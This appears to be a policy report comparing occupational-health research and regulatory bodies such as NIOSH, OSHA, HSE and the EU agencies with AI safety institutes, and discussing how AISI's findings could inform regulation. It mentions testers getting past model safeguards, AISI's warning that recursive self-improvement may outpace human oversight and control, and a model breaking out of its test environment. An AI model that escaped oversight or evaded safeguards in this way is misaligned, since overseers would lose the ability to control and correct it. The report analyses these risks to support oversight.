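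OSHA suffered a second defeat in 1992, when a federal appeals court threw out a single rule that set or updated limits for 428 air contaminants, lowering 212 existing limits. The court rejected the whole rule because OSHA had not shown a significant risk and a feasible remedy for each substance. The decision ended OSHA's attempt to regulate many substances at once. Most of OSHA's limits still date from its first two years, when Congress let it adopt existing standards without the usual procedure.

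### Silica, 1974 to 2016

Silica dust was already a known hazard when NIOSH took it up. The Labor Department had made a film warning of silicosis in 1938, and OSHA had limited exposure since 1971. OSHA's limits allowed about 100 micrograms of pure quartz dust per cubic metre of air in most industries and about 250 in construction and shipyards. The construction limit relied on counting particles, but laboratories later switched to weighing the dust.

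In 1974 NIOSH recommended limiting exposure to respirable crystalline silica to 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over a working day of up to ten hours in a 40-hour week. It also recommended air monitoring and medical checks. OSHA published a notice that year saying it was considering a rule along these lines, but no proposal followed, according to *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

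OSHA took up silica again in 1997. It consulted small businesses in 2003 and sent a draft to OMB in February 2011. Under the governing executive order, OMB normally has 90 days to review a draft, with a possible extension, but it kept this one for two and a half years. OSHA published the proposal in September 2013, held hearings the following spring and announced the final rule on 24 March 2016.

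OSHA's new silica limit was 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift, the number NIOSH had proposed 42 years earlier. OSHA expected the limit to save more than 600 lives and prevent more than 900 cases of silicosis a year, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*. OSHA found that a significant risk remained at 50 micrograms but judged that most industries could not reliably achieve a lower level.

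Employers and unions both challenged OSHA's silica rule in court. Employers disputed OSHA's projections and said compliance might not be feasible, while unions wanted stronger medical surveillance and protection for workers already showing signs of disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2016). In December 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected all the employers' objections. It agreed with the unions on one point and told OSHA to reconsider its decision to leave out protection for workers whom a doctor advises to leave dusty work.

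The 42 years had several causes. For the first 23, OSHA had other priorities. The next 16 went into analysis, consultation and the wait at OMB. Public comments, hearings and drafting of the final text took only two and a half years. Shortening the public stages would have saved little time and would have weakened the record that later held up in court.

### How long OSHA standards take

GAO examined all 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months), including 39 months after the proposal. Times ranged from 15 months, for a rule on 428 air contaminants that a court threw out, to about 19 years, for a standard on scaffolds.

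Procedures have multiplied since 1980, but the average time to complete a standard has not risen steadily. It was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. Deadlines seem to have helped, as the nine standards for which Congress or the courts had set a timetable took 55 months on average. However, Congress had also waived some of the usual steps for at least three of these, so deadlines alone do not explain the shorter times.

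The average probably understates the delay. It covers only standards that OSHA finished, so it leaves out the silica standard, on which OSHA was then 15 years into a second attempt. It also counts from OSHA's announcement that it is working on a rule, which may come long after NIOSH made its recommendation.

The officials and experts GAO interviewed blamed the delays on added procedures, changing priorities and the demanding standard of court review. The records did not always support any explanation. Revae Moran, who directed the study, said her team sometimes could not tell why a standard had taken so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes her as saying that 19 years for the scaffold standard "doesn't necessarily make sense".

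OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency standard without hearings if workers face "grave danger", but it must replace that standard with a permanent one within six months. It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of the standards, at least in part. In the last of these cases, OSHA estimated that a lower asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths from six months of exposure, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA did not use the power again until the Covid-19 pandemic.

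GAO's one formal recommendation was that OSHA and NIOSH work together more regularly. The two had sometimes carried out separate risk assessments of the same substance, such as hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer. OSHA officials thought sharing the work could save several months per standard, which is useful but small compared with the average of 93 months. The saving also depends on NIOSH having enough staff. *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) points out that OSHA still depends heavily on NIOSH's research and health hazard evaluations. The 2025 layoffs at NIOSH therefore threaten OSHA's rules as well.

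### The German committees

In Germany, the binding Hazardous Substances Ordinance requires employers to assess the dangers of the substances they use and to protect their workers. A Committee on Hazardous Substances writes technical rules, including exposure limits, that spell out what this means in practice. Its members include scientists and representatives of employers, trade unions, state authorities and accident insurers. BAuA, the federal research institute, runs the committee's secretariat and supplies scientific groundwork, and the labour ministry publishes the rules.

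Employers who follow a technical rule can normally presume that they are complying with the ordinance. They may use another method if it protects workers at least as well, but they must be able to show that it does. Most follow the rules because that is easier, so the rules have much of the effect of law although they are not law.

For carcinogens, the committee uses two levels of risk over a working life of 40 years. Exposure that would give more than 4 workers in 1,000 cancer is intolerable. Below 4 in 10,000, the employer does not have to do more. Between the two levels, the employer must have a plan to reduce exposure, and the duties grow stricter as the risk rises. The upper level is looser than OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, but OSHA must prove that a risk exceeds its benchmark before it may regulate at all, whereas the German levels determine how urgently an employer must act.

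This saves time in several ways. The committee does not have to prove that every firm can comply, since a firm with unusual problems may find its own solution. Employers and unions argue their case before publication, so they have less reason to sue afterwards. The committee can also revise a rule by making another decision, without new hearings. In 2011 a commission of scientists proposed a much lower limit for ordinary dust that reaches deep into the lungs, and by 2014 the committee had cut the limit from 3 milligrams per cubic metre to 1.25.

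The same case shows the drawbacks of negotiating limits. The new limit was looser than the scientists had proposed, and employers had until the end of 2018 to meet it in full. A committee that needs employers' consent will tend to settle on a limit they can accept, and outsiders see less of the bargaining than they would at an OSHA hearing. Workers without a union and small firms outside the trade associations have little say in it. The committee is also not always fast. It agreed on a limit of 50 micrograms for silica dust in 2016, the same year as OSHA.

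### Fixes and standards for AI

A finding about an AI model can go to the developer, into a technical guideline or standard, or to a minister.

The developer can act on a finding the fastest. If a tester gets past an AI model's safeguards and explains how, the company can fix the weakness before launch without a proposal, hearing or lawsuit. Anthropic has changed its safeguards after British and American tests. But the company decides whether a weakness is worth fixing, and it can launch the model without fixing it.

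Larger steps, such as pausing work on a model, have also been voluntary, and each company could end its pause when it liked. OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether its rivals were taking similar care, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, WSOC-TV reported.

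OpenAI's worry about its rivals is an argument for common standards, and its leaders have proposed some. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A company whose model was about to pass a set threshold would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

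The proposed unit of measurement is *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next words of a text, which OpenAI would use alongside other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the score misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A limit on perplexity would therefore depend, for now, on the developer's own reports, whereas an inspector can verify a silica reading with a pump and a filter.

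AI institutes can help here because they specialise in measurement. The international network has joint guidance on testing, and AISI has promised details of new standards for the G20 to discuss. 10 Downing Street presents the companies' part as a request, saying that the Prime Minister has "asked" them to be transparent and is "offering" AISI's expertise to evaluate their models.

A voluntary standard can become binding if a law adopts it. The 10 ppm limit for benzene was a voluntary standard in 1969 and became federal law two years later. OSHA standards draw on about 200 such documents, according to GAO, and most of the versions OSHA uses have not changed since it adopted them. Industry bodies have updated theirs, so an employer who follows current good practice can break OSHA's rules. Tests for AI models go out of date much faster than rules for ladders, so a statute that named a particular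 test would soon require developers to run an obsolete one.

The German arrangement handles this better, because a committee can revise the technical rules while the duty in the ordinance stays the same. The EU's AI Act works similarly. A developer that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, and a code of practice fills part of the gap until standards exist. But a presumption of compliance makes sense only if the measures work. Wet sawing demonstrably cuts silica dust, but AISI's directors could not give the same assurance that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable AI systems. If a committee wrote those techniques into a rule today, developers could claim compliance while the danger remained.

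### Advice to ministers: the AISI letter

AISI's most prominent finding so far went by the third route. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November 2026. The four-page letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham used the letter in his evidence to the Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers on behalf of the House of Commons, and the government published it that afternoon at his request.

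The letter is mainly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. AISI said this "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. Burnham read out AISI's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI said it believed this but remained "highly uncertain", The Straits Times reported.

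Some of the underlying evidence comes from AISI's own measurements of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures support the claim that capabilities are growing quickly. They are much weaker evidence that oversight will fail to keep up, which is harder to measure and is where AISI's uncertainty matters most.

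OSHA could not have issued a standard on such a basis, because AISI gave no probability. The three justices in the benzene case wanted proof that a significant risk was more likely than not, and the asbestos court rejected a projection drawn from long-term studies of workers. An adviser, however, can warn a minister of a danger that he cannot yet quantify, which is an advantage when a hazard changes within months.

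Burnham responded at once. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, offered AISI's help to other countries and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027. Its four principles are human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, which includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because he had already heard from two heads of AI laboratories and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened the week before.

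None of these measures requires developers to do anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament when AISI wrote its letter, would set a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but the deadline would apply to essential services, data centres and IT providers. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country.

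Some laws elsewhere do bind developers. In the EU, the AI Office can act on findings, including alerts from its scientific panel, and can fine companies that break the AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they have taken national and international standards into account, and follow the framework. AISI's work could therefore gain legal force abroad before it does at home, if developers' frameworks incorporated a standard it helped to write.

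*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Despite the delays, NIOSH can send its criteria documents to an agency with the power to act on them, but AISI has no such agency for advanced AI models. The separate British regulator that some have proposed would fill that role. If Parliament also gave it the Mine Act's 60-day deadline, the regulator could not do what OSHA did with silica after 1974 and let a recommendation lapse without explanation.

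## Whether research should be kept apart from regulation

Britain could pass AISI's findings to a new regulator or make AISI the regulator. The usual argument for having two bodies is that researchers estimate risks more honestly if they do not also have to defend a rule. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the best-known American study of the question, advised regulators to keep assessing risks distinct from setting rules, but not to move the two tasks into different agencies. Experience since then suggests that where researchers sit in government matters less than whether they can publish their estimates and whether anyone has to respond to them.

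### The argument for separation

The argument has three premises:

- Estimating a risk is a scientific task.
- Deciding how much risk to accept is a political task.
- A body that does both will bend the estimate to suit the decision.

If all three are true, a government should keep the estimate out of the regulator's hands. Each of them faces a serious objection.

Estimating a risk is clearly scientific only when there are enough data. Suppose 10 in 100 rats develop fatal tumours at a dose 100 times higher than the one workers breathe. If rats and people are equally sensitive and the risk falls in proportion to the dose, about 1 in 1,000 workers will die. If the body can repair the damage below some threshold, perhaps none will. The experiment fits both assumptions, but OSHA's benchmark is one death in 1,000, so the agency could regulate only if it assumed proportionality rather than a threshold.

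Richard Lemen, who ran the NIOSH division that developed recommended standards, described three such extrapolations to the council's committee in *Statement on Priority Setting and Quantitative Risk Assessment*: from high doses to low ones, from animals to people, and from the laboratory to workplaces where people also smoke and drink. The committee called the choice between such assumptions "risk assessment policy" because it can involve policy as well as science. Moving the scientists to a separate institute does not remove these choices and may make them harder for the public to see.

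Accepting a risk is widely seen as a political decision, since some people bear the danger and others the cost of reducing it. But politicians can seldom state a limit without expert help. If a minister decided that no AI model may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, someone would still have to choose the test, the number of attempts and the score that counts as serious help, and those choices would set much of the limit. NIOSH makes a similar judgement when it starts from a risk of one extra cancer in 10,000 workers.

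There is some evidence that regulators let policy influence their estimates, or at least begin to act before the estimates are ready. In 1979 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was considering action against nitrite, a meat preservative, before its own scientists had evaluated the critical data. The committee also observed that OSHA's 1980 guidelines on carcinogens reflected the policy views of the officials then in charge, and that their successors planned to change the guidelines to match their own views.

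But a separate institute can also favor one side. Lemen said NIOSH should weigh concerns about workers' safety "in favor of the individual worker", which is a reasonable aim for a public health body but not a neutral one. The committee found it difficult to tell whether separation had kept policy considerations out of NIOSH's risk assessments.

### What the National Research Council concluded

Congress asked for the study after bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The committee's 14 members came from universities, industry, a trade union and research organisations. They compared agencies that assessed risks in the office that wrote the rules, in a separate office, or through an outside body.

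They found no clear advantage in any of these structures. They concluded that the main problem was a lack of data, and that reorganising the agencies would not produce more. Full separation would also make the assessors less responsive to the regulator's needs and deadlines.

NIOSH and OSHA are an example of research and regulation separated by law. Congress intended OSHA's standards to follow closely from NIOSH's recommendations, but relatively few recommendations led to standards. Lemen counted about 118 NIOSH documents with recommended standards since 1972. In its first ten years OSHA issued permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. The National Research Council attributed the gap to the difficulty of coordinating two organisations in different places that answered to different departments. Before 1976 NIOSH chose its subjects with little or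 no involvement from OSHA, so its recommendations often concerned hazards that OSHA had no plans to regulate.

OSHA meanwhile hired its own health scientists, and from 1976 both bodies assessed risks. The committee described this as duplication rather than true separation, and GAO was still finding duplicate assessments in 2012. Separating the bodies had therefore not kept risk assessment away from the regulator, which needed its own scientists to write rules and defend them in court.

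Lemen nevertheless made a good case that the regulator should not be the only guide to NIOSH's research, because NIOSH also had to look for emerging hazards. His example was turning coal into liquid fuel, which employed few people but seemed likely to grow. The American industry never became large, so the work protected fewer workers than NIOSH had expected. An institute that studies only what a regulator already plans to control will avoid such misjudgements but will tend to miss new hazards.

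Instead of reorganisation, the committee recommended that regulators put each risk assessment in writing, explain their choice of assumptions and have independent scientists review major assessments before proposing a rule. OSHA had been publishing its assessments only as part of its proposals. The committee also wanted all agencies to follow common guidelines, and it criticised NIOSH for having no written guidelines. NIOSH eventually published an account of its methods in 2020 and summarised it in the trade magazine ISHN.

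The committee acknowledged that its conclusions about structure were a matter of judgement. It studied mainly the 1970s. It did not study other countries because it thought their political institutions were too different.

### One dust, three arrangements

The United States, Britain and the European Union each assessed silica dust under different arrangements, which allows a rough comparison. The limits below are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

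| Arrangement | Scientific finding | Binding limit | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIOSH advises OSHA | 1974: NIOSH recommends 50 | 2016: 50 | 42 years |
| Britain: HSE has its own scientists | 2002: HSE estimates that 2.5% of workers exposed to 100 for 15 years will develop silicosis | 2006: 100 | 4 years |
| European Union: a scientific committee advises the Commission | 2003: the committee recommends a limit below 50 | 2017: 100 | 14 years |

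Britain was the fastest, but its limit left workers at considerable risk. HSE's own estimate implied 25 cases of silicosis per 1,000 workers at the new limit. HSE published that figure and defended the limit, arguing that industry could not reliably measure and control lower levels. In this case, the combined body did not hide the risk to justify its decision. It may have underestimated what industry could do, since OSHA found ten years later that most industries could meet a limit of 50.

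HSE's arrangement has practical advantages. HSE's inspectors can enter a workplace and take samples or damaged equipment for its laboratory in Buxton, Derbyshire, to examine, so the scientists do not depend on the employer's goodwill. The scientists also see the problems inspectors face. But they compete with the inspectors for the same budget, and the laboratory sells services to companies that HSE may inspect.

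The table cannot show that structure caused the differences. OSHA, unlike British regulators, has to satisfy American courts, and Britain was lowering a much looser limit of 300. Separating research from regulation probably contributed to OSHA's early inaction, but it does not explain the later wait at the White House.

The European Union tried a third arrangement. In 1995 the European Commission set up the Scientific Committee on Occupational Exposure Limits (SCOEL), a group of scientists who recommended limits on health grounds. The Commission then consulted governments, employers and unions before proposing a limit. For carcinogens, the member states and the European Parliament made the final decision.

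SCOEL ran into difficulty because its work overlapped with that of the Risk Assessment Committee at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers much of the EU's chemicals law. Both committees assessed N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent that can harm unborn children. SCOEL recommended a limit of 40 milligrams per cubic metre of air, while ECHA's committee arrived at about 14. A joint task force discussed their methods, but the figures remained far apart, and employers faced different numbers under workplace law and chemicals law.

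In 2019 the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment took over the work of the Scientific Committee on Occupational Exposure Limits. The move reduced duplication without giving the scientists power to set workplace limits. The agency has a different committee to assess the costs and benefits of restricting a chemical, so it keeps that assessment separate from the assessment of risk, much as the National Research Council had advised, though both are done within the same agency.

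In 2018, for example, ECHA's committee recommended a benzene limit of 0.05 ppm. In 2022 the EU adopted a limit of 0.2 ppm, four times as high but still well below the American limit of 1 ppm. Anyone can compare the two European figures and ask the politicians to justify the difference.

### Two proposals for Britain

*Guardrails for growth*, the Commons business committee's November 2026 report, closely follows the argument for separation. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the requirements. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend services whose risks a company cannot control.

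Under this plan AISI would still influence the limits, because ministers would depend on its tests. The committee partly deals with that by saying companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. That would require AISI to publish its reasons for choosing a test as well as the result, except where the details would help someone cause harm.

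In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, proposed a single independent body to oversee AI companies, monitor harms, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted one regulator "to set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, as quoted in LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

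The two committees were looking at different problems. The Joint Committee's concerns included discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that people cannot effectively challenge, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Many of these harms appear when an employer or a public authority uses AI. A complaint about a biased recruitment system can both provide data for monitoring hazards and start an enforcement case, so it makes sense for one body to do both jobs. Combining them is less helpful for a dangerous capability that a laboratory has not yet released, because nobody outside the laboratory can complain about it.

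A combined body would also have to monitor the effects of its own codes, so the officials reporting a code's failure would work for the organisation that had written it. Independent review would reduce this problem, as it would have for the American agencies in the 1970s.

Computer Weekly reported that Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee, compared the proposed regulator to the one for medicines. Medicines regulators both assess and enforce, since they examine trial data and decide whether a company may sell a drug. But the company has to produce the data and prove its case. Without a similar rule, a combined AI regulator would have to find the evidence of danger itself.

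Existing British regulators told the committee that they would rather have a body to coordinate them than a single powerful regulator, because AI has so many uses. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, raises a related objection to licensing AI models the way the FDA licenses drugs. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body could understand the whole range of risks or resist pressure from the industry and its opponents. His objection is strongest against a body that sets policy for every use of AI. The Commons committee's regulator would have a narrower task, but its power to stop a launch would attract the same pressure.

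The government has adopted neither plan. It had made no commitments by the deadline for responding to the Joint Committee, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It has also rejected a proposal to let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office said Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent misuse elsewhere.

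### How the United States sidelined its own testers

An adviser can be sidelined when nobody has to consult it, as happened in the United States in 2026. When the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the decision formally came from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Yet according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre was only peripherally involved in that decision and in the administration's moves to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

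CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. The chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

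This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds work on AI safety. Because the account does not include what CAISI advised, it cannot show that the decisions were wrong. It does show that being in the right department is not enough, since CAISI, unlike NIOSH, was inside the department that signed the order and still seems to have had little influence.

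Publication might have helped, since unions and scientists could cite NIOSH's silica recommendation even while OSHA ignored it. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so outsiders had no official finding to compare with the government's decision.

Then in October the White House gave yet another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, 120 days to study AI risks and recommend a federal response, TechRadar reported. The centre already works on some of the force's subjects, including cyber security, biosecurity and standards.

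Like CAISI, AISI cannot enforce its advice, but Transformer considers AISI more influential. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and one of its leaders also advises the Prime Minister. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's much larger budget may explain some of that difference. AISI's influence on government also depends on personal connections, which a new prime minister could end without changing any law.

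A duty to respond would be more durable. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish CAISI's assessment, with any dangerous details removed, and explain any decision that departed from it. He could still overrule the centre for reasons of trade or foreign policy, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

### Would enforcement powers cost an institute its access?

The most practical argument for keeping AISI separate is that developers might stop cooperating with a body that could punish them. The EU has accepted that risk. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Office can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to restrict the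 model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself an offence.

It is too early to tell whether developers have become less open under these powers. The AI Office has the same potential conflict as HSE. It also has a second one, because it promotes the development and use of AI in Europe. Its safety and compliance staff work in different units but under the same leadership.

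Aviation offers some evidence that people speak more freely to a body separate from the regulator. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and near misses. Many distrusted the FAA because it could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. This arrangement encourages candour while letting the FAA keep its inspectors and its power to punish.

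Voluntary access to AI models is already unreliable, which has to be weighed against the danger of losing it. In 2024 a Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 followed two years later.

Some developers now say they would accept compulsory rules. OpenAI has called for national safety regulation with independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *'Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's Amodei proposed including audits and independent evaluators in AI laws. These companies can afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals, and supporting regulation in general is easier than handing over a particular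 model. Still, their statements weaken the claim that a legal duty would end cooperation.

Under the Commons committee's plan, developers could keep much of their candour with AISI if the regulator compelled access and AISI ran the tests. But they would know that AISI's evidence could lead to a ban, so Parliament would have to specify what AISI may pass on. The results of compulsory tests should go to the regulator. AISI could keep confidential anything else a company's engineers volunteer, except in cases of serious danger. NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, and AISI's should not cover a model that has broken out of its test environment.

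## Boards, membership and advisory committees

Parliament could write rules on what AISI may pass to a regulator, but someone would have to check that AISI follows them, and someone has to decide what it studies. Older institutes leave much of this to boards and committees, which do four different jobs:

- directing the institute, which means approving its plans and budget and supervising its head
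- setting the research agenda
- reviewing the science, to find out whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow
- representing the people who live with a hazard or pay to control it

Someone suited to one of these jobs may not be suited to another. A union official can explain that masons take off their respirators on hot days, but may not be able to check a risk estimate. A statistician can check the estimate but has no mandate to decide how much risk the masons should accept.

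| Institute | Directs it | Sets the agenda | Reviews the science | Represents those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-OSHA | Management Board | Management Board | No standing body | Management Board |
| Canada's CCOHS | Council of Governors | Council of Governors | Committees it may appoint | Council of Governors |
| Quebec's IRSST | Joint board | Joint board | Outside scientists | Joint board |
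| NIOSH | Director, under the health secretary | Director, drawing on outside councils | Board of Scientific Counselors, until 2025 | NACOSH, in part |
| UK AISI | Director, under ministers | Director and ministers | No statutory body | Nobody |
| US AI centre at NIST | Commerce Department, through NIST | Commerce Department and NIST | No body of its own | A consortium, in part |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |

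### Who sits on the workplace boards

The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) collects and shares information on workplace hazards, and the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS) does similar work. Both have boards with real authority, while the American bodies have only an advisory role. The National Advisory Committee on Occupational Safety and Health (NACOSH) advises the labor and health secretaries, and the Board of Scientific Counselors advised NIOSH's director.

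The details below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/126 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Government of Canada's *Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1985), OSHA's *National Advisory Committee on Occupational Safety and Health Charter*, signed in September 2026, and an older charter published by NIOSH. The IRSST is a private non-profit organisation, so its own by-laws, rather than a statute, set the rules for its board and membership.

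| Body | Seats | Who appoints | Term | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-OSHA Management Board | One government, one employers' and one workers' member per country; 3 from the Commission; 1 non-voting expert | Council of the EU; Commission; European Parliament | 4 years, renewable | Majority; two-thirds for budget, work programme and director |
| CCOHS Council of Governors | 13 provinces and territories, 4 workers, 4 employers, 1 chair | Federal cabinet | Up to 4 years; chair up to 5 | Left to by-laws; a majority of governors is a quorum |
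| IRSST board | Equal numbers from unions and employers | Set by by-laws | Set by by-laws | Set by by-laws |
| NACOSH | 2 management, 2 labour, 2 health professions, 2 safety professions, 4 public | Labor Secretary; the health secretary designates 4 | 2 years, removable at any time | None in the charter |
| NIOSH Board of Scientific Counselors | 15 experts, of whom 4 may represent industry and labour | Health secretary | Up to 4 years | None in the charter |

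EU-OSHA's voting rule prevents any one group from controlling the agency. With 27 member states, the board has 84 votes: 27 each for governments, employers and workers, and three for the Commission. Passing the budget requires 56 votes, so employers and workers, who have 54 together, cannot pass it alone. If one of the three groups votes against it, the other two and the Commission can still pass it with 57.

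Those calculations assume full attendance. In January 2024 the board had 65 votes, including delegated votes: 24 from governments, 21 from workers, 17 from employers and 3 from the Commission (EU-OSHA, 2024). Ten votes against would have defeated any measure that needed 56, so each of the three main groups could have blocked it alone.

EU-OSHA's board has 85 members and normally meets once a year, so it cannot supervise the agency closely. The agency therefore also has an Executive Board of eight, drawn from the same groups, which meets three times a year and prepares decisions.

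Workers' and employers' governors no longer hold a majority on the council of Canada's CCOHS. In 2003 they held 22 of its 40 seats, 11 for each group, according to the Government of Canada (2003). A 2010 law cut them to 8 of 22. They have more influence on the smaller executive board, where the two groups must have equal numbers and together hold at least half the seats. The act also requires CCOHS to publish research results within 90 days. AISI and its American counterpart have no comparable duty.

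NACOSH has much less influence over its own work. Its members can only offer advice, whereas an employers' or workers' group that dislikes EU-OSHA's plans can vote against them. An OSHA official must call or approve every NACOSH meeting and approve its agenda, and may adjourn it. The committee is supposed to meet two to four times a year, but it once went three years without meeting, according to Safety+Health's *Scalia renews NACOSH charter*.

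### The end of NIOSH's scientific board

The Board of Scientific Counselors judged whether NIOSH's research met high scientific standards, addressed current needs and produced useful results. The CDC (2023), NIOSH's parent agency, announced in September 2023 that it had renewed the board's charter for two years. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists the board among 75 advisory committees that the health department terminated in 2025. A CDC list still names an official responsible for the board, but the list is probably out of date, because it also names officials for other boards that Public Citizen counts as terminated.

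NIOSH also lost the Safety and Occupational Health Study Section, founded in 1960, in which outside scientists scored applications for its research grants. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the White House called the committees it dissolved "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not explain individual decisions. Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason in NIOSH's case, since the board's older charter put its annual cost, including staff, at about $96,000.

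Committees that Congress had written into law fared better. NACOSH has a new charter, and in March the health department rechartered the board that advises on radiation and worker health (HHS, 2026). Public Citizen does not list the mine safety research committee, which dates from the Mine Act of 1977, as terminated. The Board of Scientific Counselors was created under a general power to set up advisory bodies, and its charter would lapse unless renewed. An AI institute's scientific review committee would be more secure if it were established by statute, though that would not guarantee meetings, since NACOSH was idle for three years.

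The contribution of such committees is hard to measure. Public Citizen reports that a committee on hospital infections, since terminated, made 540 recommendations and that the CDC put 90% of them into its guidelines. That adoption rate doesn't measure whether patients did better. Hilary Babcock, a former member, told Michigan Public that the CDC's staff know the research but do not work in hospitals, so they need help turning findings into workable guidance. AISI's testers have the same gap in their knowledge, since they may know exactly how a model breaks into a network without knowing which systems a hospital can shut down at night.

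### How NIOSH sets priorities with outsiders

Since 1996 NIOSH has worked with outside partners on a National Occupational Research Agenda, rather than letting a board choose its research. For the first version it consulted about 500 organisations and individuals and settled on 21 priorities. The version for 2016 to 2026 covers ten industry sectors, such as construction and mining, and seven health and safety topics that apply across sectors, such as hearing loss.

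Each sector has a council of volunteers from companies, unions, universities and public agencies. The council reviews injury and disease data, identifies gaps in knowledge and drafts research objectives. NIOSH publishes the draft for comment, and the council revises it. The result is a national agenda that universities and other funders can also use.

NIOSH then decides separately which projects to do itself, comparing them by *burden*, *need* and *impact*. Burden is the harm a hazard causes, including deaths, injuries and costs. Need is whether there is a knowledge gap that NIOSH is well placed to fill. Impact is how likely people are to use the findings to prevent harm.

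This method gives outsiders influence without letting them direct the staff. But volunteers need an employer who will give them time off work, so large companies and national unions can take part more easily than a small stone workshop.

Sector councils would suit AI institutes, because hospitals, banks and electricity companies could each tell AISI which attacks would hurt them most and which tests would help them prepare. The burden score would work badly for AI because it ranks hazards by past harm. Nobody has yet died from a pathogen that an AI model helped to design, so the score would rank that danger last. An AI institute would have to score possible harm as well, and its estimates would be much less certain than a count of deaths.

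### Britain, the United States and Japan

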